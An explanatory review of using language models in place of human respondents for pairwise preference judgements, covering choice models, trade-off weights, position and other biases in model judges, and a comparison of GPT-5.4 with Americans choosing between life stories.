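# Biases of language models as stand-ins for human pairwise judgements

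## How pairwise choices become trade-off weights

In a pairwise comparison, a respondent judges which of two options is preferable, better or more important. Psychologists have used these comparisons for measurement since L. L. Thurstone gave them a statistical theory in 1927. Economists, political scientists and health planners use them for preference elicitation, which means collecting choices or ratings to learn what people value and by how much. The result is usually a trade-off weight, the amount of one good that is worth one unit of another.

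Researchers now put the same questions to language models. A model respondent is a language model that answers a preference question in place of a person, whether or not the prompt gives it a persona. Models are attractive because collecting weights from patients, doctors and managers is slow and hard to repeat, while a model can supply them on demand for every new condition, as Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. Some human respondents are also hard to find, particularly when a study needs specialised expertise, as *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) notes for market research.

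A model's answers may differ from human answers because it favours whichever option comes first, makes circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A), or trades one good for another at a different rate. How much each difference matters depends on how the weights are calculated from the choices.

### Why ask about pairs

Most people can't readily say how many minutes of waiting an extra hour of clinic time is worth, so when an analyst asks for a number, they often guess. Choosing between two concrete options is easier. Conjoint analysis, a market research method that values a product's features from people's judgements of whole products, also moved towards choices. Respondents scored each product in early versions and picked one from a set in later ones, which is closer to what shoppers do.

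The Global Burden of Disease study measures ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). These are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with illness, with each year of illness multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments and funders compare health programmes by their cost per DALY averted. The answers used to set the weights can therefore affect these comparisons. For the study's 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals supplied the weights, using a difficult technique that asked them to trade the lives of healthy people against the lives of disabled people. Critics objected to both the technique and the panel.

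For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the public instead (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two hypothetical people in different states of health and said which was healthier, a question that people with no schooling could answer. About 30,000 people took part, through household surveys in five countries and an open web survey, and made 379,492 choices covering 220 health states.

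The results changed some weights a lot. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to about 0.20, so a thousand people living with blindness for a year now count as roughly 200 lost years of healthy life instead of 600. Salomon and colleagues suspect that part of this drop came from asking "who is healthier", which leaves out much of what makes blindness a misfortune.

Choices of this kind place the health states relative to each other but do not locate death or full health on the same scale. Salomon and colleagues therefore also asked some web respondents to compare the total health benefit of two programmes. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) repeated the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and their paper, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, gives the exact form of the question. The first programme prevents 1,000 people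 from getting an illness that kills quickly. The second prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong illness that does not kill. Someone who finds the two equally good when the second programme helps 5,000 people is treating that illness as one fifth as bad as death, a weight of 0.2.

The European respondents coped well with the simple pairs but badly with the programmes. Increasing the number of beneficiaries from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made the second programme far more popular, but the share choosing it rose by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. Haagsma and colleagues took this as a sign that many people were answering at random, which moves every share towards 50%. In a fitted choice model, answers that do not depend on the options shrink the estimated coefficients towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Haagsma and colleagues dropped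 the programme questions and used the scale from the 2010 study instead.

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried another approach and included "full health" and "being dead" among the options in the pairs. This raises a problem if every respondent picks full health over a mild cold and over everything else. Pairwise methods estimate the distance between two options from how much respondents disagree about them, so unanimous choices put no upper limit on how far ahead full health is.

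### From choices to a ratio

Suppose a hospital has to decide how many hours a week to open a unit for minor injuries. More hours shorten the average wait but tie up staff. One plan has a 90-minute wait and 60 opening hours; another has a 94-minute wait and 48 hours. The first saves 4 minutes and costs 12 hours. Boresta and colleagues use this pair to illustrate a logit model, the standard statistical model for choices between two options. In plain units it reads:

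log-odds of choosing the shorter wait = a × (minutes saved) − b × (extra hours) + g × z

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it. They are 0 when the choice is even, about 1 when the probability is 73%, and about −1 when it is 27%. The coefficient a is how much each minute saved raises the log-odds, and b is how much each extra hour lowers them. In the last term, g measures the advantage of being listed first. Because z is +1 when the shorter-wait plan comes first and −1 when it comes second, moving a plan from second place to first raises its log-odds by 2g, whatever the plan contains.

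Here is an invented set of answers to two such pairs, each shown in both orders.

| Minutes saved | Extra hours | Place of the shorter-wait plan | Share choosing it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | first | 55% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | second | 27% | −1.0 |
| 8 | 12 | first | 73% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 12 | second | 45% | −0.2 |

Averaging the log-odds over the two orders removes the order term, because g is added in one order and subtracted in the other. The averages are −0.4 for the pair that saves 4 minutes and +0.4 for the pair that saves 8. The extra 4 minutes therefore add 0.8 to the log-odds, so a is 0.2 per minute. Substituting a into the first pair gives 0.8 − 12b = −0.4, so b is 0.1 per hour. The order effect is half the difference in log-odds between the two orders, or 0.6, which is equivalent to three minutes of waiting.

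The trade-off weight is a divided by b. One minute off the average wait is worth two opening hours a week.

We divide a by b because each coefficient mixes how much respondents care about something with how consistently they answer. If a second group has the same priorities but is less attentive, both coefficients might halve, to 0.1 and 0.05. Its choices would then be closer to 50% on every pair, but a minute would still be worth two hours. Groups that differ in consistency can therefore be compared by the ratio, but not by either coefficient alone. The ratio is unreliable when a and b are both close to zero, as they will be for a respondent who hardly looks at the options, because it then divides noise by noise and can take almost any value.

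Planners often want the weight as a share between 0 and 1, but that share depends on the units. Boresta and colleagues define the weight on waiting as the waiting coefficient divided by the sum of the two coefficients. In minutes and hours, the example gives 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67. But Boresta and colleagues first rescale the outcomes so that 15 minutes of waiting and 63 opening hours each count as one unit. The coefficients then become 3 and 6.3, and the weight on waiting is 0.32. Waiting now looks like the smaller concern, although the answers and the trade-off haven't changed.

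### One score per option

Many options, such as health states, jokes and descriptions of people, do not break down into a few measured attributes. For these, the Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score and sets the log-odds of choosing one over another equal to the difference between their scores. An option that scores one point above the other is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points above is chosen about 88% of the time. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so pairwise choices alone cannot determine where the scale's zero lies.

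The hospital model without its order term is a special case, in which a plan's score is −a times its wait minus b times its hours. Salomon and colleagues used the closely related probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, and gave each of the 220 health states its own coefficient. Developers fit the same structure to human comparisons of language models' answers when they train a model on human feedback.

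Giving each option a single score is a strong assumption. It implies that the options lie on a single line and that the log-odds add up along it. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

### Order effects and cycles

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. A respondent with this bias might pick the 90-minute plan when it is in the first row of the table, then pick the 94-minute plan when the rows are swapped. Order agreement is the share of pairs for which a respondent chooses the same option in both orders.

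Order agreement and position bias are related, but low order agreement can occur without position bias. Someone who always takes the first option has an order agreement of zero, while someone who tosses a coin has an order agreement of about 50% and no position bias. Order agreement also depends on the pairs, because even a strong bias towards the first option will not change a choice between a mild cold and terminal cancer.

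Haagsma and colleagues gave about 2,100 of their respondents the same pair of health states as the first question and again as the fifteenth. The chance of picking the same state both times was 75% when the order of the pair stayed the same and 73% when it was reversed. Nearly all of the inconsistency was therefore present without a swap, and reversing the order added about two percentage points. A model with an order agreement of 73% would match these people, but if it always repeated its choice when the order stayed fixed, its inconsistency would come entirely from the order.

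Preferences are intransitive when a respondent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no single ranking fits. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

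Choices vary from one asking to the next, so a single cycle may be an accident. Researchers therefore define transitivity on choice rates, in a weaker and a stronger form:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

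With the earlier rates of 70% and 80%, the weak form requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and the strong form requires at least 80%. A respondent who picks A over C 60% of the time satisfies the weak form but not the strong one. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that the weak form holds exactly when some ranking exists in which the higher option of every pair wins at least half the time. It also adds stricter versions for language models, which tend to answer with high certainty. In these versions, if A beats B and B beats C at least 90% of the time, A must also beat C at least 90% of the time.

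If choices fail the weak test, no ranking fits the majority choices. If they fail only the strong test, a ranking can still fit, but the Bradley-Terry model is ruled out, as is every other model that gives each option a single score and adds independent noise of the same form. Scores from these models can still summarise the choices, but they cannot be the process that produced them. According to a review cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, there is little evidence that people fail the weak test and plenty that they fail the strong one. A language model that fails only the strong test may therefore be no less coherent than the people it replaces.

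### Three kinds of agreement with people

Studies that compare models with people tend to report one number for agreement, which readers take to support at least three different claims, depending on the use they have in mind.

Human inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict what a particular person will choose. If people who compare the same pair twice make the same choice 75% of the time, and the two answers are independent draws, even a perfect predictor would be right between 75% and 85% of the time, depending on how the uncertainty is spread over the pairs.

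A model can reproduce a group's average preference while predicting individuals' choices no better than chance. If half of a population prefers each option, for example, a model that picks at random matches the average. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that synthetic answers came close to the human average for people with a given set of characteristics but aligned only weakly with the individuals whose characteristics the researchers had used. Averages are also steadier than individuals among humans. The scores from each of Salomon and colleagues' surveys correlated with the pooled scores at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh (0.75).

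Political scientists usually measure average preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between profiles (of candidates, for example) whose attributes vary at random. As *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains, the main quantity of interest is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute changes level and the others vary as designed. An AMCE is a difference in probability, so it shrinks when respondents answer carelessly, even if their priorities stay the same.

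The remaining claim is that the model reproduces people's trade-off weights, and high agreement on choices is poor evidence for it. In the hospital example, suppose people would give up at most two opening hours to save a minute of waiting, and the model would give up at most six. Both choose the shorter wait if it loses less than two hours per minute saved, and both reject it if it loses more than six. They disagree only between those values. For example, people reject a plan that gives up 12 hours to save 4 minutes, but the model accepts it. A test with few pairs in that range would show nearly perfect agreement even though the model's weight is three times the human one.

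Two groups can also have exactly the same weight even though their choice rates differ on every pair, as the inattentive and attentive groups described earlier did. A planner who needs to know how much a minute is worth in opening hours should therefore compare the model's ratio with the human one directly, on pairs close enough to the human point of indifference that a wrong ratio would change the choice.

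## Order effects when models compare texts and job applicants

Researchers first noticed position bias in language models when they began using one model to grade the answers of others. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a test in which a model reads two chatbots' answers to a question and picks the better one. Their paper and *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) both reported that swapping the order of the answers could change the verdict, most often because the model favoured the answer it read first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that 25% to 50% of verdicts changed in this early work and the studies that followed it. Marketing researchers had described a similar bias in people answering multiple-choice questions by 1984.

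A language model that judges two answers does much the same task as one that stands in for a survey respondent comparing two hospital plans, but researchers have studied model judges far more often.

### What swapping the order can show

A judge that picks the same position in both orders contradicts itself, because of either position bias or guessing. The three judges below are invented, and each compares 100 pairs in both orders.

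| Judge | Same text twice | First place twice | Second place twice | Same answer if nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Has firm views on 50 pairs, otherwise takes the first text | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Has firm views on 50 pairs, otherwise takes the first text if both are good and the second if both are poor | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

All three judges have an order agreement of 50%, so that measure can't distinguish them. Counting how often each position wins when a judge contradicts itself identifies the judge that always falls back on the first text. The judge that tosses a coin and the judge whose preferred position depends on quality both split their contradictions evenly. To tell these two apart, the researcher has to repeat each pair in the same order and see whether the answer changes.

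Some models are highly consistent judges but still strongly biased by order. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, gave almost identical verdicts on every repeat in Norman and colleagues' tests (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), yet it favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of its choices. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons of summaries in which the verdict of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 depended on the order. The model chose the later summary in 794 of them and the earlier one in only one, while the other 113 followed no fixed pattern.

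### Recent models

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. They measured how far the share of choices for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. This is a net figure, in which preferences for the first and second positions cancel out, so a judge like the last one in the table would score zero.

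Order effects look worse when measured by the share of verdicts that change. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has models compare chatbot answers that contain advertising, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after a swap in 30% to 32% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27% to 28%, counting changes to and from a tie. *mimeo* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders 54% to 88% of the time, depending on the question, and a version of GPT-5.6 did so 54% to 79% of the time. *CodeHOI* (2026) has the newest judges. Its four models, working at high reasoning effort, changed their preference in 11.7% to 20% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed most often. They were comparing computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, a very different task from answering a survey question.

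These results don't give a stable ranking of models by order bias. GPT-5.4 was among the more biased judges on MT-Bench, but in *LLMAdBench* it was the only one of eight models whose fitted order term (the counterpart of g in the hospital model) was compatible with zero throughout.

The position a model favours can change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer, the model chose the first position 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% of the time for the essays.

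The layout of the prompt also affects which position a model favours. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in both orderings for 52% of pairs, and whichever was second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first in both orderings for 7% of pairs and the second for 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction for order effects estimated on one questionnaire may therefore be wrong for another with a different layout, even if the model is the same.

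Brocai and Becker think researchers worry too much about contradictions, because most of them fall on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and on 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Reversing the verdict on two nearly equal texts does little harm to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict on only 22% of these pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. This argument is weaker for trade-off weights, which depend heavily on close pairs because those show where a respondent stops accepting an exchange.

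### Job applicants and paint colours

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied how the position a model favours depends on the quality of the options. They asked three small models which of two CVs belonged to the stronger candidate and which of two paint colours was better for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini wrote the CVs in four tiers of quality for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents. Within each tier, Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither option consistently won, then showed each pair in both orders, with different names attached to the CVs.

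Each CV came first half the time, so without position bias the first place should win about 50% of comparisons in every tier. This is how often it actually won:

| Quality of both CVs | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first candidate when both were excellent and the second when both were weak, although they switched at different points. They showed a similar pattern with colours. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour test on a much larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It chose the first colour 91% of the time in the most suitable tier and 2% of the time in the least suitable (onyx against obsidian).

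Averaging over tiers would hide much of this. Llama 3 8B chose the first CV 43% of the time overall, which looks like a mild bias towards the second. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with a reference point formed in training, so good options gain and bad ones lose, but they did not test this.

The figures are extreme partly because Yin and colleagues selected pairs of nearly equal options. When they compared options from neighbouring tiers, the better one won more often, so order does not override every difference in quality.

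Yin and colleagues tested whether order only settles ties or overturns real preferences by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0 a model gives almost the same answer every time, and at 1 its answers vary. In an invented example they use to explain the logic, a model assigns a value of 5 to option A and 5.1 to option B, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2.

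- **At temperature 0**, A wins when it is first (5.2 against 5.1) and B wins when it is first (5.3 against 5). The model looks indifferent.
- **At temperature 1**, add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. A now wins 62.5% of the time when it is first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when it is first.

Across both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, a preference that the bonus had hidden. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile. In 600 trials per pair at temperature 1, they found a statistically significant preference in eight of twelve colour pairs and five of twelve CV pairs. In those pairs, the order had led models to choose the option they otherwise chose less often. Most of these preferences were slight, such as 56% to 44%, so the mistake would usually matter little. The largest among the CVs was 66% to 34%.

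With three options, some models favoured the middle one, which Yin and colleagues call a centrality bias. GPT-4o-mini did so in three of the four CV tiers, and at temperature 0 it always chose the middle colour in one tier. Llama 3 8B showed no sign of this bias.

Claude 3 Haiku also favoured some names over others, even though all the names were common among white Americans. Without any preference among names, each of the 30 would have won about 32 of the three-way comparisons, but Christopher Taylor won 62 and Nicole Harris won 8. Models also tended to favour women, though order usually mattered more. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both candidates were of the same gender. Gender mattered more than order for Claude 3 Haiku on the best CVs, where the woman won 71% of the time and the first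 candidate only 55%.

Yin and colleagues say they know of no reports of people showing the reversal with quality, the centrality bias or the name bias, but they did not test people themselves. People do show order effects in job interviews and elsewhere, though these can be as small as the one Haagsma and colleagues measured.

### Estimating an error rate without right answers

In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) tried to use contradictions between a model's answers to estimate how often a single answer is wrong. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Qwen compared 100 texts of each of five kinds, including poems, slogans and paragraphs of made-up words.

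The method assumes that the texts have a true ranking. In its simple form, every answer has the same probability e of being wrong. The two answers about a pair are then both right with probability (1 − e)², both wrong with probability e², and contradictory with probability 2e(1 − e).

The other form allows position bias by using two error rates, e₁ when the better text comes first and e₂ when it comes second:

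probability of a contradiction = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Swapping the error rates e₁ and e₂ doesn't change the contradiction rate, so the contradiction rate can't show which place a model favours. It also can't show whether there is any bias, because 40% of pairs produce contradictions both when the error rates are 0% and 40% and when they are both about 28%.

Li therefore repeated the comparisons up to three times in each order. But even a single swap provides some of the missing information. A model picks the first option both times with probability (1 − e₁)e₂ and the second option both times with probability e₁(1 − e₂). The first probability minus the second is e₂ − e₁, the difference between the error rates. Li's method loses this information because it counts both kinds of contradiction as a draw.

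To estimate the error rates, Li gave each text a score equal to its wins minus its losses. With no errors, 100 texts would score 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Li simulated many error rates and kept the one that made the scores depart from this sequence most nearly as the real scores did. For ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) on poems, the uniform rate was 13%, and the separate rates were 15.5% when the better poem came first and 10% when it came second. For most models and meaningful texts, the two separate rates were close, which would suggest little position bias.

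That conclusion is doubtful. If ChatGPT had a uniform error rate of 13%, it would contradict itself on about 23% of pairs, and the two separate rates would give about 22%, but it contradicted itself on 39%. Errors concentrated on close pairs could explain the gap, because they barely change the scores. The contradictions also look systematic. Their rate was 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03% over three runs of 4,950 pairs, whereas with independent random errors, two runs would typically differ by more than half a percentage point.

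The method fails on the made-up words. Qwen picked the same position in both orders for 99.9% of pairs, which is almost pure position bias. Li estimated a uniform error rate of 50%, the same as for random guessing, and separate rates of about 40% for each order. A model that always picks one position is wrong 0% of the time in one order and 100% in the other, but Li searched only for rates up to 50%. The estimates are better read as a measure of how much a model's errors disturb a ranking.

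### What the usual remedies remove and leave

The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and either average the answers or count contradictory answers as a tie. This keeps either option from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't recover a preference that position bias has hidden. For example, if a model always picks the option shown first, every option scores 50%. In *WARP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of comparisons when contradictions were counted as ties.

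Sampling many answers at a higher temperature gives an estimate of the model's choice probabilities, which keeps more information than a single pick. The researcher can then average the log-odds over the two orders, as in the hospital example, or add an order term to the Bradley-Terry model, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to 1977. Averaging pair by pair works even if the order effect differs between pairs, but a single order term for the whole data set is suitable only if the effect is constant. Yin and colleagues' results contradict that assumption. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also contradicts it, because its judges called two identical texts a tie in both orders but showed order effects once one text displayed citations. Sampling also adds no information when the answers never vary. On the weakest CVs, all three of Yin and colleagues' models chose the CV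 shown second every time, even at temperature 1.

**Allowing ties.** Total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings when Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the ordinary question, even though the option should let a judge avoid guessing. GPT-5-mini reversed its preference less often, but in 26% of pairs it called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its contradiction rate rose from 53% to 70%.

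Ties also change what counts as a good score. A judge that guesses at random, calling a tie 80% of the time and splitting the rest evenly, agrees with itself in 66% of pairs.

**Reasoning before answering.** Zarei and colleagues also had judges write an analysis of both summaries before comparing them on four criteria, such as coherence and informativeness. Combined with the "equal" option, this cut disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to a criterion-by-criterion comparison with neither remedy. That baseline was usually less consistent than simply asking which summary was better. Compared with asking that simple question and forcing a choice, the combination did better in seven of eight settings and worse in one.

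Much of the new consistency came from ties. Judges called a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. Ties may be accurate for near-identical summaries, but they provide little information for estimating a weight. Zarei and colleagues had no human judgements, so they could not tell whether the more consistent verdicts were also closer to those people would give.

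Scoring options one at a time removes the effect of order within a pair. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the CVs significantly changed which one the models chose.

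Scoring each text separately may also limit the influence of superficial features. Suppose a model gives one of two otherwise equal CVs 7.1 instead of 7.0 because of the name. The name changes the score by only a tenth of a point, but in a forced choice with little randomness it would decide the outcome every time. Zarei and colleagues found a similar effect with length. The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. After they held the summaries to a fixed length, the figure fell to 57%.

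It is less clear how much the pairwise format itself contributes. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured some names in forced choices, while Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in the scores and shortlisting decisions of their four models, but the models and CVs also differed. Length had almost no influence on any of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, even in pairwise comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that cheap models strongly prefer longer texts and frontier models don't. It also points out that comparisons alone can't show whether a model prefers longer texts for their length or their quality. Order bias is easier to isolate because a researcher can swap two texts without changing either.

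Scoring options one at a time makes a model's preferences harder to compare with people's. An analyst can still estimate trade-off weights by relating the scores to the options' attributes, but people's weights usually come from choices. A difference between the model's weights and people's could then come from scoring instead of choosing, as well as from replacing people with a model.

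## Americans and GPT-5.4 choosing between life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) had about 2,900 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between the same pairs of life stories, then used the same method to estimate how much income the Americans and the model would give up for a longer life. This is the most direct way to test a model respondent, and the results are the strongest evidence so far that a language model can reproduce human trade-off weights.

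Governments need this weight to decide whether a lower speed limit or cleaner air is worth the cost. Economists usually infer it from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but the people who take those jobs may not be typical, and most people are bad at judging small changes in their risk of death. People choosing between finished lives don't have to judge probabilities.

### The stories and the questions

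In one story, Mia Cassopolis grows up in Tennessee, plays folk music in a band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The text has blanks for her year of birth, income and age at death. A research assistant wrote 28 templates like this, half about women and half about men. Abdel Haq and colleagues then varied five attributes at random:

- **Age at death:** between 60 and 90.
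- **Household income:** between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation.
- **Year of death:** between 2000 and 2019, which together with the age fixes the year of birth.
- **Hardship at work:** a sentence about stress or setbacks, in one of the two stories in a quarter of pairs.
- **Good health:** a sentence or clause about health before the final illness, added in the same way.

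Mia's age at death is randomly set to 62 or 88, so if people choose her more often when she dies at 88, other details such as the boots and the band can't be the reason.

This produced 21,270 different pairs. Each respondent read six of them and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair. Most came back about four weeks later for six more, one of which repeated an earlier pair exactly. Abdel Haq and colleagues dropped people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They weighted the remaining respondents to match American adults on age, gender, race, education and income.

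The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs one at a time and told it to answer as an adult American. For the direct answers, they wrote the beginning of its reply and let it add only the letter A or B. For the reasoned answers, they had it reason about the choice first, at a medium reasoning setting.

Abdel Haq and colleagues collected GPT-5.4's answers before publishing any human results, so the model could not have copied those results. Chandra et al. (2025) had publicly registered the survey in *Living Large or Long*, but the registration describes the design and contains no results. GPT-5.4 may still have learned from other research on what people would pay for a longer life.

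### Separating guesses from disagreement

GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better than another person did. Two people who read the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time for direct answers and about 68% for reasoned ones. The corresponding correlations were 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36. Because each story was about equally likely to win, the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

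This is a lower bar than it seems, because another person is a poor predictor. They sometimes answer carelessly and may have unusual tastes. Abdel Haq and colleagues used the repeated pairs to separate these two causes. When shown a pair again, people made the same choice 74% of the time (a correlation of 0.49), while GPT-5.4 did so about 92% of the time when answering directly and 94% when reasoning.

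The calculation assumes that respondents either answer from a settled preference or guess. If a share r of answers are guesses, a respondent's two answers correlate at (1 − r)², because they are related only when neither is a guess. People's answers correlate at 0.49, so 1 − r is 0.70 and about 30% of their answers are guesses. For GPT-5.4, the share is 9% for direct answers and 6% for reasoned ones.

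Two people agree with each other less often than one person agrees with herself. Guessing alone would make these rates equal, so people's true preferences must differ. When a share q of people truly prefer the first story, the chance that two people's preferences match minus the chance that they differ is (2q − 1)². This is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when opinion is evenly split. Its average over all pairs of stories is 0.217 / 0.489, or 0.44. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that q follows a symmetric beta distribution, and conclude that on an average pair about 80% of people prefer one story and 20% the other.

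A respondent who always sided with the majority would match a random person's true preference 80% of the time and miss it 20% of the time. The difference between these rates, 0.59 before rounding, is the correlation. Because both the person and GPT-5.4 sometimes guess, the highest correlation direct answers could achieve is 0.59 × 0.70 × 0.91, or 0.38. Their actual correlation is 0.33, which is 86% of that maximum. For reasoned answers, the figure is 92%.

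Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret these percentages as the share of pairs on which GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference. They assume that it picks a side at random on the remaining pairs and is right on half of them, so its settled choice would match the majority on about 93% of pairs when it answers directly and 96% when it reasons.

The 86% and 92% estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that start at about 63% and 67% and include 100%. Both estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of q. If opinion split by the same margin on every pair, the split that fits the data would be 83% to 17%, and the estimates would fall to 77% and 82%, the lowest that any distribution gives.

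The same calculation shows how much room there was for improvement:

| Predictor of one person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 68% |
| What most people truly prefer (estimated) | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |
| What that person truly prefers (estimated) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 comes close to 71%, the best any respondent can do without information about the individual. Getting closer to 85% would require knowing how each person differs from the majority.

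### How often people repeat their own choices

The repeat rate of 74% is typical. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published political science experiments on subjects such as candidates, immigrants and housing developments. They repeated each respondent's first question a few moments later, with the two profiles swapped. People chose the same profile 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the experiment, and nobody reported noticing the repeat. In another survey, with a week between rounds, the rate was 79.5%. People repeated their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions on similar subjects 87% to 97% of the time, so the inconsistency seems to come from comparing whole profiles.

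Clayton and colleagues instead assume that people report the opposite of their true preference with probability t, and so repeat a choice with probability 1 − 2t(1 − t). A repeat rate of 75% gives a t of about 15%. This matches the 30% guessing rate in the life-story survey, since half of all guesses are right by chance.

Repeat rates are lower when there are more options and more time has passed. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked people in central Germany the same questions about wind farms eleven months apart. Each question had three options, and 59% of choices matched, compared with 33% for random guessing. The amounts people were willing to pay were steadier, and only one attribute showed a statistically significant change. Liebe and colleagues also review three earlier health studies, which had two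 options and gaps of up to four months, and in which 76% to 87% of choices matched.

Some of these rates may be too high. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* reports that people who agreed to a retest had been more consistent in the first survey than those who declined, and the life-story repeat rate also covers only people who came back. Even so, GPT-5.4 repeated its choices more often than people did in any of these studies, so surveying it in their place would make opinions look more stable than they are.

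### From coefficients to weights

To estimate the weights, Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the chosen story from how the two stories differ in each attribute. It also has a term for which story came first and a term for each template. Income and length of life enter as logarithms, so their coefficients describe the effects of proportional changes. The table gives GPT-5.4's coefficients as multiples of the human ones.

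| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Longevity | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Being shown first | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

As in the hospital example, each weight is a ratio of two coefficients, so dividing a multiple by the income multiple gives the model's weight as a multiple of the human one:

| Weight, in terms of income | Model's weight / human weight | 95% interval for the error |
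|---|---|---|
| Longevity, direct | 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45 | −2% to +91% |
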